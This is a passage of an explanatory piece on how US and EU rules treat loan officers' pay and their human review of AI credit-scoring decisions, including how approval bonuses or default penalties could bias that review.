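| US home mortgage | Allowed if the loan's terms do not affect the payment | No general federal requirement |
| US small-business loan | Outside the mortgage pay rule | No general federal requirement |
| EU mortgage or other consumer loan | Conflicts with the directives on consumer lending | Required in many cases under data protection or consumer law; the AI Act adds duties from December 2027 |
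| EU loan to a company | No specific ban, but a bank's variable pay should also reflect credit quality | The applicant's rights under the GDPR and the AI Act's credit-scoring rules do not cover the company |

For the US mortgage, Regulation Z separately requires the lender to make a reasonable, good-faith determination, based on verified information, that the borrower can repay. This should stop the officer from approving a loan because the applicant seems confident. But like the underwriting reviews in the US volume-pay pilot, it could miss a bad impression that the officer kept out of the file.

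The officer could also meet most of the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. A trained officer who has full authority to reverse the model and is not afraid to use it meets the requirements for competence and authority, even if the $600 payment leads the officer to approve nearly everyone. Applicants might welcome such a reviewer, but those who later default could be worse off than if the officer had upheld the denial.

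Suppose an EU lender instead pays the officer a salary and imposes a heavy penalty for every default. Pay then does not depend on the number of loans accepted, which avoids that conflict with the directives. But the officer has a strong reason to uphold every denial. If a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case, the lender may struggle to convince a court that the officer, rather than the model, made the decision.

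In Europe, loans to companies have the fewest legal safeguards on either officers' pay or human review, and small-business loans in the United States have similarly few. Lenders therefore have to rely mainly on their own pay contracts and checks to make sure officers use soft information well. That information can be most valuable when the borrower is a small firm.
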